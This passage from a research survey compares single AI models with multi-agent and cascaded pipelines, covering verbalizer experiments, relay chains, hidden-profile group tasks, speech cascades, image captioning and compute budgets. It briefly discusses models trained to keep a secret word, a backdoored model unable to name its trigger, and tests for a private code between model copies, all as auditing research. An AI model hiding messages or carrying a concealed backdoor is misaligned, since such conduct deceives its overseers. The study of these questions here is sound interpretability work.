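Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the two copies had developed a private code by altering the descriptions before the reconstructor read them. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so most of the recovered information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. Condensing the descriptions to two or three sentences reduced the score substantially.

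They also tested whether a description captured something that affects the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and used the verbalizer to describe the hidden state at the line break. The description mentioned a rabbit, although the model hadn't yet written the second line. The researchers then changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, edited related words to match, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's hidden state changed the rhyme about half the time, and the line then usually ended in "mouse" or "house". The original description had therefore captured at least part of a plan that wasn't yet in the text.

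Descriptions of hidden states preserve themes better than details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, a verbalizer correctly identified the subject but named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Removing true claims from descriptions hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but false claims related to the passage also helped the reconstructor. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction shows only that a text identifies a hidden state, not that it describes the state truthfully. A trained reconstructor can use a sentence that is false but distinctive, whereas a coder that received the same sentence in a message would probably treat it as a fact.

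The missing variance may not matter much, because the score treats all differences between vectors alike, whether or not they affect an answer. On one classification test, descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's hidden states improved only from 83% to 86% during training, while reconstruction improved much more. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions can even lose useful content as reconstruction improves. When they trained verbalizers for Qwen3-8B over 500 rounds, all their measures of useful content rose sharply in the first 100. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal when a book excerpt was written or to name a plausible technique behind a mathematical answer.

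A single vector also holds only part of the model's state. Bazzani and Mossing studied versions of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. For six of the words, the verbalizer revealed the secret better when given a hidden state from an early layer, even though it had been trained on a later one. A verbalizer that received hidden states from 28 layers at once also did better on these words.

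#### Knowledge that a model doesn't report

The same study helps distinguish information that text can't carry from information that a model fails to put into text. Bazzani and Mossing chose three facts that may help a model predict the next word but that an assistant has little reason to mention: the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 phrasings, showing it either the document or only descriptions of four to eight of its own hidden states, taken from random points in the document.

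For almost every phrasing, the model was more accurate with the descriptions. The descriptions were in English, so English could express the information that was missing from the model's answers to direct questions. The failure also depends on the model, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the documents alone than Qwen did with either source.

This interpretation assumes that the verbalizer reported what was in the hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a verbalizer is a full language model and could draw its own inferences. Some of the gain would then come from the extra computation rather than from information Qwen had already worked out.

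They also suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable", meaning that the model represents it in a form it can't put into words. For example, a model with a hidden backdoor may be unable to name the trigger even though other tools can detect it in the hidden states. They don't know how common such cases are, but they have still been able to use the method to audit models. In a divided system, only this kind of information would be lost because of text itself, since a better message could include the rest.

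### Describing a structure in prose

When the content of a message has an exact form, researchers can check whether the writer expressed it correctly. In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) generated 2,450 arithmetic expressions with two to eight operations and varied nesting. One model turned each expression into a short word problem without mathematical symbols, and another tried to recover the expression from the word problem alone. A computer algebra program then checked whether the two expressions were equivalent. Each of 16 models played both roles, paired with every model, including itself.

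Pairs drawn from the four strongest models recovered 74.7% of the expressions on average, while pairs drawn from the 12 open-weight models recovered 9.4%. The best pair, with GPT-5 writing and Gemini 3.1 Pro reading, reached 92.9%, and the same two models reached 88.5% with the roles reversed. For Gemma-3-27B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the choice of writer changed the result by 60.4 percentage points, because Gemma was a fairly good reader but a very poor writer.

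To find out where the failures arose, Suau and colleagues checked whether any of the 16 readers had recovered the right expression from each word problem. If one had, they attributed the other readers' failures to reading, since the word problem must have been adequate. If none had, they attributed the failure to the writer. By this rule, writers caused at least 73.6% of the failures. More readers could only lower the figure, because one might succeed where all 16 had failed.

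English can state any of these expressions unambiguously, if awkwardly, for example by naming each intermediate result before using it, so the language isn't the obstacle here. Training on about 3,600 examples also made every open-weight model a better writer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the untrained models. Training on an unrelated set of operations helped all of them too, but not enough to match the strongest models.

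The choice of prose still caused some of the loss. When Suau and colleagues replaced the word problems with exact notation, the Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters recovered 85% to 88% of the expressions, 18 to 20 points more than with the best prose. Models below 4 billion parameters did about equally badly with both, because they weren't fluent in the notation. Agents in real systems can usually include formulas or code in a message, and they can often reason before writing, which the experiment didn't allow. The experiment therefore measures the loss from requiring prose more than the loss from using text.

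### Repeated handoffs

In a long pipeline, information may have to survive many handoffs. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested this with a version of the telephone game. They marked 26 details in an invented 195-word news story about the renovation of three libraries, including names, dates, percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt. They gave the story to a copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next agent. Each later copy saw only the previous copy's message and received the same instruction, and the chain ran for 100 steps.

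Across 100 such chains, an average of 8.8 details survived, or 34%. Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps, after which the number settled at about nine. Basic elements of the story, such as who and where, tended to last, while supporting evidence, quotations and hedges soon disappeared. A final agent asked to rewrite the message for a human reader didn't restore the missing details. Readers found texts that had gone through such chains more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts.

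Doubt about the budget is no harder to put into words than the budget itself. The agents dropped such details because they were instructed to pass on only what was important, and each had to decide what counted without knowing what a later reader would need.

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave agents the opposite instruction, to pass on everything. Each brief contained 12 invented facts about a software migration, a technical incident or a delivery operation, such as who was responsible, which deadline applied and what the recipient must not do. It went through six handoffs in one of five formats:

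- free prose
- prose with an instruction to include every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly
- JSON, a structured data format, with six fixed headings
- triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object
- lines that pair a label with a value

After each handoff, a strong model answered 12 questions using only the latest message, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

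When a strong model relayed the brief, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six handoffs in every format. Prose with the instruction to copy exactly preserved 100% in messages averaging 143 tokens, while JSON preserved 99.8% and averaged 194. Most of the small loss in the structured formats occurred when the first agent converted the brief. Zeng also had the agents analyse which item was most urgent before forwarding the brief. This made their output 24% to 53% longer but changed the share of surviving facts by less than two percentage points.

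A weak relay, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, lost much more. After six handoffs, between 61.2% and 81.7% of the facts survived, depending on the format. Prose with the instruction to copy exactly again did best, though it had kept 96.2% after the first handoff. JSON kept only 80.0% after the first handoff, because the weak model made mistakes when converting the brief, but it lost just 4.7 more points over the next five, while free prose lost 21.8. Triples are also structured and lost 20.7 points, so structure in general doesn't explain JSON's stability. Zeng suggests that a fixed set of headings gives every fact a stable place, though the model may also have seen more JSON than triples in training.

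Structured messages preserve errors as well as facts. In another experiment with the weak model, Zeng replaced the name of the person responsible with a wrong name after the third handoff. The wrong name was still there after the sixth handoff in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format, and in 97% of those that used JSON. In chains without the replacement, the correct name survived about as often. The error did not detectably damage the other 11 facts in any format. The agents could not have corrected the name, because nothing else in the message indicated who was responsible. The experiment doesn't show whether a structured message would help an agent notice an error that contradicts another fact.

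The large difference between these two studies is probably due in large part to their instructions, but the texts, models and chain lengths differed too. Zeng also contrasts the strong model's results with an experiment by Ao and colleagues, in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation. Zeng's explanation is that agents in such pipelines transform the content at each stage, whereas agents in the relay only had to restate it. Passing text through many agents doesn't by itself destroy facts, at least over six handoffs between strong models told to keep everything, but agents in most real pipelines have to do more than restate text.

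### Facts spread over several agents

Relay experiments give the first agent all the facts. In a hidden-profile test, each member of a group has only some of them, and no one can find the right answer without hearing from the others. Social psychologists devised these tests to study human groups. According to *Consilience* (2026), a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that groups spent much more time discussing facts that everyone had than facts only one member had. These groups were also significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

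In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) turned the test into HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks for language models. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people: a town across a bridge, a town through a tunnel, or a hill. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the hill's walking trails, which makes the hill look like a poor choice. Each agent also has one fact of its own: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving only the hill. The agents don't know that the others have different information.

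Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best group result, at 67.1%, which was 31 points below its result with full information. Discussion helped larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents less, raising accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three but by only 0.6 points in groups of seven.

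To find out whether the agents failed to share their facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways on 18 of the tasks:

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises what the others have disclosed in each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| For two rounds, each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then all sum up and vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
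| The first message from each agent automatically includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that text was an adequate channel. The private facts were written in English, and once every agent could read all of them, the groups were nearly always right. At most 7.4% of GPT-4.1's attempts and 1.8% of Gemini's failed because the agents misread or misused facts they could see. In ordinary discussion, the agents mostly didn't mention the decisive facts.

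Telling the agents to share wasn't enough. In a separate experiment on three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups reached 46.7% accuracy when told to share all information and 36.7% when told only that the agents might know different things. Single agents given all the facts from the start reached 73.3%. Longer discussion didn't solve the problem either. Accuracy peaked at 23.3% after 15 rounds and fell to 13.3% after 20. Li and colleagues observed that weaker groups quickly agreed on an option that the shared facts favoured, while agents in the best groups noticed when another agent mentioned something new and asked for more.

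The gap between 30.1% and 80.7% is a loss from dividing information, not from a shortage of compute, because the groups generated far more text than the single agents. But its size is a poor guide to the loss on ordinary tasks. Most HiddenBench tasks come from a set of 200 candidates, of which Li and colleagues kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 usually solved when it had all the facts and usually failed when it didn't. The tasks are also designed so that the shared facts point towards a wrong answer, which gives agents a reason to stop asking questions. And the models date from 2025, so newer ones may be better at drawing out what others know.

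Automatic disclosure also works unusually well in these tasks because each agent has only a few sentences to disclose. The planner, by contrast, would have to forward all 10,000 tokens of its input to the coder. Receiving a sender's full context can make the receiver less accurate, as it did in one of Xie and colleagues' tests.

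## Speech, image and compound pipelines compared with single models

In a pipeline of separately trained components, the receiver may be unable to use the sender's full context. A language model trained only on text can't process a recording, so a speech recogniser has to send it a transcript, which leaves out the speaker's tone. This kind of cascade is the clearest case of capabilities split between models with separate weights. A speech language model instead takes in audio and writes its answer without first producing a transcript.

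### When a transcript is enough

Let A be a recording, T its transcript and Y the correct answer to some question about the recording. The transcript is task-sufficient text when it loses almost no information about the answer, meaning that I(A;Y|T) is close to zero. Suppose someone says "great, another meeting", the words are equally likely to be sincere or sarcastic, and the tone always reveals which. If the question is whether the speaker was sincere, the transcript loses one bit, which is all the information needed to answer it. The transcript loses nothing if the question is what the speaker was talking about.

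In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) predicts that when I(A;Y|T) ≈ 0, a speech model and a cascade that uses the same language model will give the same answer to each example, even when that answer is wrong. This prediction is stronger than the mathematics implies. Zero loss means only that an ideal predictor would do no better with the recording than with the transcript, and two imperfect systems could still be equally accurate but err on different examples. The hypothesis is therefore also a claim that speech models work by recovering the words and then reasoning over them much as a text model would.

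### Speech models and matched cascades

Billa compared three speech models with cascades, in which the recogniser Whisper transcribes the speech and passes the transcript to a language model. Each cascade used the language model its speech model was built on: Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox, Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-mini for Phi-4-Multimodal. Google doesn't publish Gemini's weights, so Billa compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with a cascade that used Qwen2.5-7B instead. Without matched language models, a difference in reasoning ability can look like a difference in how the systems handle sound.

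Four of the six tasks use written items that a text-to-speech program read aloud: trivia questions, news stories to sort into four topics, film reviews to label as positive or negative, and commonsense questions with five options. The other two use clips from television shows: 2,610 lines from *Friends* to sort into seven emotions, and 690 clips to label as sarcastic or not. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the Qwen2.5-7B cascade in the first row.

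| System | Trivia | News topic | Sentiment | Commonsense | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 38.8 | 85.0 | 88.5 | 79.3 | 51.8 | 60.0 |
| Ultravox | 37.5 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 70.5 | 39.8 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 8.2 | 80.5 | 82.2 | 62.8 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 14.9 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 61.1 | 30.2 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4 | 83.6 | 89.7 | 80.2 | 51.9 | 68.1 |

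The labels in the first four tasks apply to the written items, so the synthetic voice could add nothing to a perfect transcript. Only transcription errors could remove information needed for the tasks, and they had little effect. When Billa replaced Whisper with a much smaller version, the cascade's accuracy fell by 2.6 points on trivia and by less than one point on the other three tasks.

To compare individual answers, Billa used Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

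κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of examples on which two systems agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two systems that agree on 90% of examples when chance would give 50% have a κ of 0.8. Ultravox and its matched cascade had a κ of 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on commonsense and 0.75 on sentiment. The commonsense figure fell to 0.65 when the cascade used Qwen2.5-7B instead of Llama, which means that much of the apparent difference between the two designs came from using different language models.

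When Ultravox and its matched cascade both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In 81% of these shared errors the transcription was correct, so the mistake was in the reasoning. For example, both systems classified the headline "Cisco & Microsoft Partner for CRM" as business instead of science and technology. Some shared errors on other tasks started with a misheard word. In a commonsense question, both systems misheard "mountie" as "Amante", lost the clue that the question was about Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

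Removing the text boundary therefore made little difference for Ultravox on these tasks. Qwen2-Audio fits the hypothesis less well. Its agreement with its matched cascade was 0.85 on news topics but 0.54 on sentiment, although the audio carried no useful information beyond the words in either case. The two designs can evidently process the same words differently. The comparison also matches the language models but not compute, since Whisper and Llama together have 9.5 billion parameters and Ultravox has 8.4 billion.

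#### Emotion and sarcasm

Tone should matter most for the television clips, and agreement was lower there. Ultravox and its matched cascade had a κ of 0.52 on emotion and 0.55 on sarcasm, compared with 0.30 and 0.05 for Qwen2-Audio. But the models that received the audio were mostly no more accurate. On emotion, the cascade that received only the words scored at least eight points higher than any of the three open speech models and about the same as Gemini. These systems use different language models, so their accuracy figures don't isolate the effect of access to the audio.

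Gemini's eight-point lead on sarcasm is the only sizeable advantage for a speech model on either task. The lead may come from tone of voice, or Gemini may be better at recognising sarcasm in the words.

Simple probes could still recover loudness almost perfectly, and pitch in part, from the last layers of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Billa concludes that the models keep information about the voice but haven't learned to use it, and suggests training them on pairs of recordings with the same words in different tones. A transcript loses information about emotion, so a cascade that passes on only the transcript could perform worse than a single model on tasks that depend on emotion. These models, all from 2025 or earlier, were mostly too poor at using tone for that difference to appear.

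#### Noise

Billa also added a babble of other voices to recordings of the news, sentiment and commonsense items. At the highest noise level, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, the babble was as loud as the speaker. On sentiment, Gemini fell from 90.4% to 80.2% while the Qwen2.5-7B cascade lost 2.6 points, so Gemini went from leading by 2.0 points to trailing by 5.6. The cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points across the three tasks, and the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense.

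By the data processing inequality, the transcript can't contain more information about the answer than the noisy recording it came from. The speech models therefore fell behind because they were less able to extract the words. Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio probably explains most of its advantage, and a speech model with similar training might do as well. The result is evidence for using a well-trained specialist model rather than for using text as the interface, although a cascade provides both in practice.

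*Rethinking Multilingual Vision-Language Translation* (2025) describes a similar weakness in models that translate the writing in a photograph without a separate program to read it first. One such model translated a motto on a flower pot in a picture of an office, although the motto was too indistinct to read. A single example is little evidence of how often this happens.

### Erasing text from a speech model

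If speech models recover the words internally, removing those words from their hidden states should ruin their answers. Billa tested this on Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio with a method called LEACE, which finds the directions in a hidden state that reveal a chosen property and removes them with as little other change as possible:

1. Run 1,000 recordings through the model and save the hidden states at nine layers.
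2. Find the directions from which a linear classifier could tell the first word of each recording. There were 159 of them.
3. Remove those directions at all nine layers while the model processes a recording and writes its answer.
4. As a control, remove 159 directions chosen at random.

Erasing the text directions reduced both models' accuracy to between 0.0% and 0.3% on all five tasks. Ultravox's accuracy on news topics fell from 82.9% to zero, while the random erasure left it at 78.9%. Billa takes this as proof that the models depend on an internal form of text.

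The collapse is almost too complete to support that conclusion. Sentiment has only two labels, so a model that had lost the recording's words but could still answer would be right about half the time. A score of zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers, which is plausible because the erasure continued while it was writing. The experiment shows that the models need these directions, but not whether they need them to represent what the speaker said or to write anything at all. Random erasure also lowered Ultravox's scores, by 12 points on commonsense and 22 on emotion.

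The results were less uniform when Billa removed only the 49 directions that best revealed individual characters over time. Ultravox still scored 63.8% on sentiment and 44.9% on commonsense, but only 9.0% on news topics. Qwen2-Audio fell to zero on four of the five tasks.

Another of Billa's experiments avoids the problem because it leaves the model intact. At each position in the audio, Billa used Ultravox's output layer to convert the last hidden state into its most likely token. About a third of the tokens matched words in the true transcript. Billa then gave this garbled text to a separate copy of Llama and compared its answers with Ultravox's. On news topics, κ was 0.94, slightly higher than for the cascade with Whisper, since a word such as "football" or "stocks" is often enough to identify the topic. On sentiment, κ was 0.14, and Llama was right 51.3% of the time, compared with 84.2%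 for Ultravox.

The hidden states contained recognisable text, but Ultravox was using much that this text left out, such as the negations that reverse a review's meaning. Taking one token per position is a crude way to read a hidden state, and Whisper's transcripts of the same reviews preserved what mattered. Ultravox appears to rely on something close to a transcript without having to convert it to text.

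### Captions in place of images

A transcript has one correct sequence of words, but the writer of a caption has to choose what to mention. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, measured how much information those choices lose. They collected 657 images and wrote about 50 multiple-choice questions for each, 33,027 in all. A model answered the questions from the images and also wrote a caption for each image. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, then answered the same questions from the captions.

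GPT-5 was right about 98% of the time with the images, and accuracy fell by about nine points when Qwen had only GPT-5's captions. The size of the loss depended heavily on the type of image, as these differences in percentage points show:

| Model | Product pages | Documents | Everyday photographs | Scenes for robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 4.9 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 17.0 |
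| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 25.0 | 28.7 | 34.1 | 41.8 |

Much of what matters on a product page, such as the brand and the description, is already in words. Questions about photographs often concern where things are relative to each other or small details of their appearance, which captions tended to omit. The robot scenes require still more spatial information, as well as what someone in the picture is doing and what the objects could be used for.

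Longer captions helped only up to a point. A request for a very short caption produced 21 words on average, and "Describe this image in detail" produced 317. The longer captions raised scores by an average of 33.8 points. A request for a very long caption produced 471 words and added less than half a point. Listing the kinds of information to include made captions worse, because models tended to fill in the list like a form. GPT-5's score on documents fell from 90.8% with the plain request to 72.4% with the list.

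Yang and colleagues distinguish under-described facts, which a longer caption can add, from facts that stay missing even from a longer caption, which were common in the robot scenes. The captioning model could usually answer questions about the missing facts when given the image, so the facts were available to it, and it left them out because it hadn't been asked about them.

#### How much of the gap is due to text

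The captioner in *CaptionQA* isn't given the questions, just as one agent in Chu and Shen's experiment had to send a table without being told which entry the other agent needed. A pipeline that passed the question to the captioner first would probably lose much less. Qwen, which reads the captions, is also a different model from the one that saw the image, so some of the loss may come from Qwen answering incorrectly from adequate captions.

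Yang and colleagues' choice of questions also widens the gap. They removed questions that Qwen could answer without a caption, which is reasonable in a test of captions but leaves out many easy questions. Their next step favours GPT-5's score with images, because they kept a question automatically only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave the expected answer from the image. People corrected or discarded the rest.

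The model that writes the captions accounts for a large part of the loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but Qwen's scores differed by 17.2 points depending on which of the two wrote the captions. *MetaCaptioner* (2025) reports a similar effect when the same text-only reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters, read captions from different models. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures, the reasoning model scored 65.1% with captions from the MetaCaptioner model and 56.0% with captions from a rival model. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a small reasoning model that never saw the images answered more than 75% of a set of visual reasoning questions correctly when much larger models wrote the captions.

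Putting an image into words can even help if the image stays available. *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025) compared a model answering questions about images directly with the same model writing a caption first and then reasoning with both the caption and the image in view. Writing the caption first gave better results. The caption serves as an extra step of reasoning, and no information is lost because the model keeps the image, whereas a captioning pipeline does harm by discarding it.

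### A diagnostic panel and its base model

Compound systems often divide a task among several calls to one model rather than among specialist models. One example is Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case begins with a summary of two or three sentences. The system can then output a question, a test order or a final diagnosis. A separate model has the full case file and returns only the information requested, and another model grades the final diagnosis.

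In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks tests that would distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel then agrees on the next step. Nori and colleagues first compared the panel with the same model working alone, using OpenAI's o3. A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, used GPT-5. The GPT-5 figures below come from two news reports on the later version, 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) and Antipov's *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (2026).

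| System | Correct diagnoses | Estimated medical cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 as a panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 as a panel | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| GPT-5 as a panel with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| GPT-5 as a panel with a tighter budget | 79.6% | $1,303 |

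The savings are much larger than the gains in accuracy. For o3, a single panel added 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The saving was significant, and so was the gain from combining several panels. Weaker models gained more, and the average gain in accuracy across models from several companies was 11 points. Antipov notes that GPT-5 alone was far more accurate than the doctors in the study, who were right in 36.1% of cases when using reference materials, so the panel accounts for little of that lead.

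Cost here covers tests and doctor visits but not compute. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the models at about $0.15 a case and did not try to equalise it. The model working alone also had a much simpler prompt, with instructions to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but none about cost or looking for evidence against its first idea. The comparison therefore combines the effect of dividing the work with the effects of better instructions and, very probably, more reasoning.

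One case shows how the panel gained. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel considered poisons the patient could have found in the hospital, asked about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the answer for a total of $795. The panel did better because it obtained different evidence, but o3 could have asked the same question, and a single agent given the five doctors' instructions might well have done so. Xu and colleagues' proof that one agent can play every role applies when the roles share the same weights and history. To the extent that the five doctors share them, the results support using the instructions rather than dividing the work among separate agents.

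### Training specialists separately or together

None of these studies compares specialists joined by text with one jointly trained model that had the same training compute. Billa's matched pairs come closest, but they hold only the language model constant. Ultravox has Llama's training plus its own, while the cascade has Llama's plus Whisper's, and Billa doesn't compare the two amounts.

Some indirect evidence favours separate training. Billa cites a 2024 study by Cuervo and Marxer, which found that speech language models need orders of magnitude more scale than text models for similar improvements. Text may therefore be a much more efficient source of general knowledge and reasoning ability than recordings. Billa also cites later work by Cuervo and colleagues, which found that language models adapted to speech do worse on spoken input than the original text models do on the same content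 in writing. A cascade avoids this loss because its language model still receives text, though that text may contain transcription errors.

When a single model gets an answer wrong, joint training can adjust every part that contributed, including the vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors. A text boundary removes this advantage. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* points out that a model trained on captions in place of images can't improve its vision encoder this way. In a pipeline, training on the reasoner's mistakes likewise doesn't improve the captioner unless developers create a separate signal for it, for example by rewarding captions that lead to correct answers.

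Training the model that reads captions may help less than training the model that writes them. *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* reports no significant improvement from further training a text-only reasoner, Qwen3-8B, on captions from a specially trained captioner. Perhaps the reasoner could already understand captions well. It couldn't have learned to recover details that the captioner had left out.

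## One agent against several with equal compute

Whether one agent outperforms several depends partly on what the comparison holds equal. Two systems with the same budget of thinking tokens can differ widely in how much text they read, how often they call a model and how long they take. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that a comparison might hold equal: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent attempts, and calls to tools or other outside programs. Researchers also count model calls and arithmetic operations.

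### One budget counted in different ways

Suppose a single agent can generate 1,000 thinking tokens, while four agents using the same model can generate 250 each. Every agent reads a 200-token prompt and writes a 50-token answer. In the sequential team, each agent also reads the answers of the agents before it. In the parallel team, the agents work independently and a program picks the most common answer. The model has 8 billion parameters and performs about two operations per parameter for each token. The provider charges $1 per million tokens read and $4 per million written.

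| Measure | One agent | Four in sequence | Four in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total tokens | 1,250 | 2,300 | 2,000 |
| Model calls | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Operations | 20 trillion | 37 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Price | 0.44 cents | 0.59 cents | 0.56 cents |
| Tokens written one after another, a rough guide to elapsed time | 1,050 | 1,200 | 300 |

The three systems are equal only in thinking tokens. The sequential team couldn't stay within the single agent's total of 1,250 tokens even if it did no thinking, because its prompts, messages and answers alone use 1,300. If the systems made the same number of calls, the single agent could make four attempts with 1,000 thinking tokens each. If they took the same amount of time, each agent in the parallel team could think for about 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 in all. The parallel team could therefore beat the single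 agent when both have the same amount of time, even if it loses when both have the same total tokens.

The operation counts in the table leave out attention, which takes more compute per token as the context grows, so a single agent with a very long context uses more compute on attention than four agents with short ones. The counts also treat every agent's prompt as processed from scratch, though agents that share a cache avoid some of that work.

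Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, count reading and thinking against one limit. Each agent in a debate has a window of W tokens, which has to hold the question (q tokens), a message of m tokens from each of the other n − 1 agents, and a small fixed overhead c. The room left for thinking is

g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

If an agent has a 1,000-token window and the question takes 200 tokens, it has 800 tokens left for reasoning when it reads no messages. In a group of four, an agent that reads a 150-token message from each of the other three has 350 left, assuming no overhead.

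Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many independent answers use as many tokens as a debate. If K agents debate for T rounds and read each other's latest messages, the number is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the share of an independent attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. For five agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, the debate costs as much as 35 independent answers. A comparison with five answers, one per debater, would therefore give the debate seven times as many tokens.

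The resources don't always have to match exactly. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, a team has shown an advantage over a single-agent baseline only if the baseline had at least as much of the chosen resource. If the baseline had no more of it than the team and did at least as well, the advantage is ruled out. In a reanalysis of published studies, 123 multi-agent results beat a single answer from one model, but 53 of them no longer did when the baseline combined several independent answers. Most of those 53 original leads were small enough to be due to chance.

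### Five team designs against one agent

Tran and Kiela matched thinking tokens between single-agent and multi-agent systems. They used factual questions from FRAMES and the four-hop questions from MuSiQue. Answering a four-hop question requires four linked facts, such as which studio made a certain film, who founded the studio, where the founder was born and how many people live there. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

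The single agent spent its whole budget in one call. The five teams divided the same budget evenly among their workers:

- **Sequential:** the chain of planner, workers and aggregator.
- **Subtasks:** a planner finds parts of the question that workers can answer in parallel.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the full question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer, each criticises the other's answer and improves on it, and a judge picks one.
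- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Thinking budget | Single | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
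| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent had the highest average at budgets of 500 tokens and above. As the budget rose from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, its lead over debate shrank from 3.0 points to 0.6, and its lead over the ensemble shrank from 8.5 to 0.6. Its lead over the sequential team was 3.9 points at both budgets.

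The teams that caught up with the single agent did so by using more thinking tokens. Tran and Kiela set a maximum but no minimum, and the single agent usually stopped long before it reached the larger limits. On MuSiQue with a limit of 10,000, Qwen scored 27.1% with 1,462 thinking tokens as a single agent, 24.4% with 4,465 in the debate and 24.5% with 6,230 in the ensemble. Counting prompt tokens as well would only widen the difference in compute, so measuring compute by thinking tokens didn't favor the single agent in this comparison.

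Some results differed from the averages. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9% at a limit of 5,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, the sequential team trailed the single agent by between 0.1 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES) and 9.0 points (DeepSeek on MuSiQue). Its average deficit was 2.4 points on FRAMES and 5.5 on MuSiQue.

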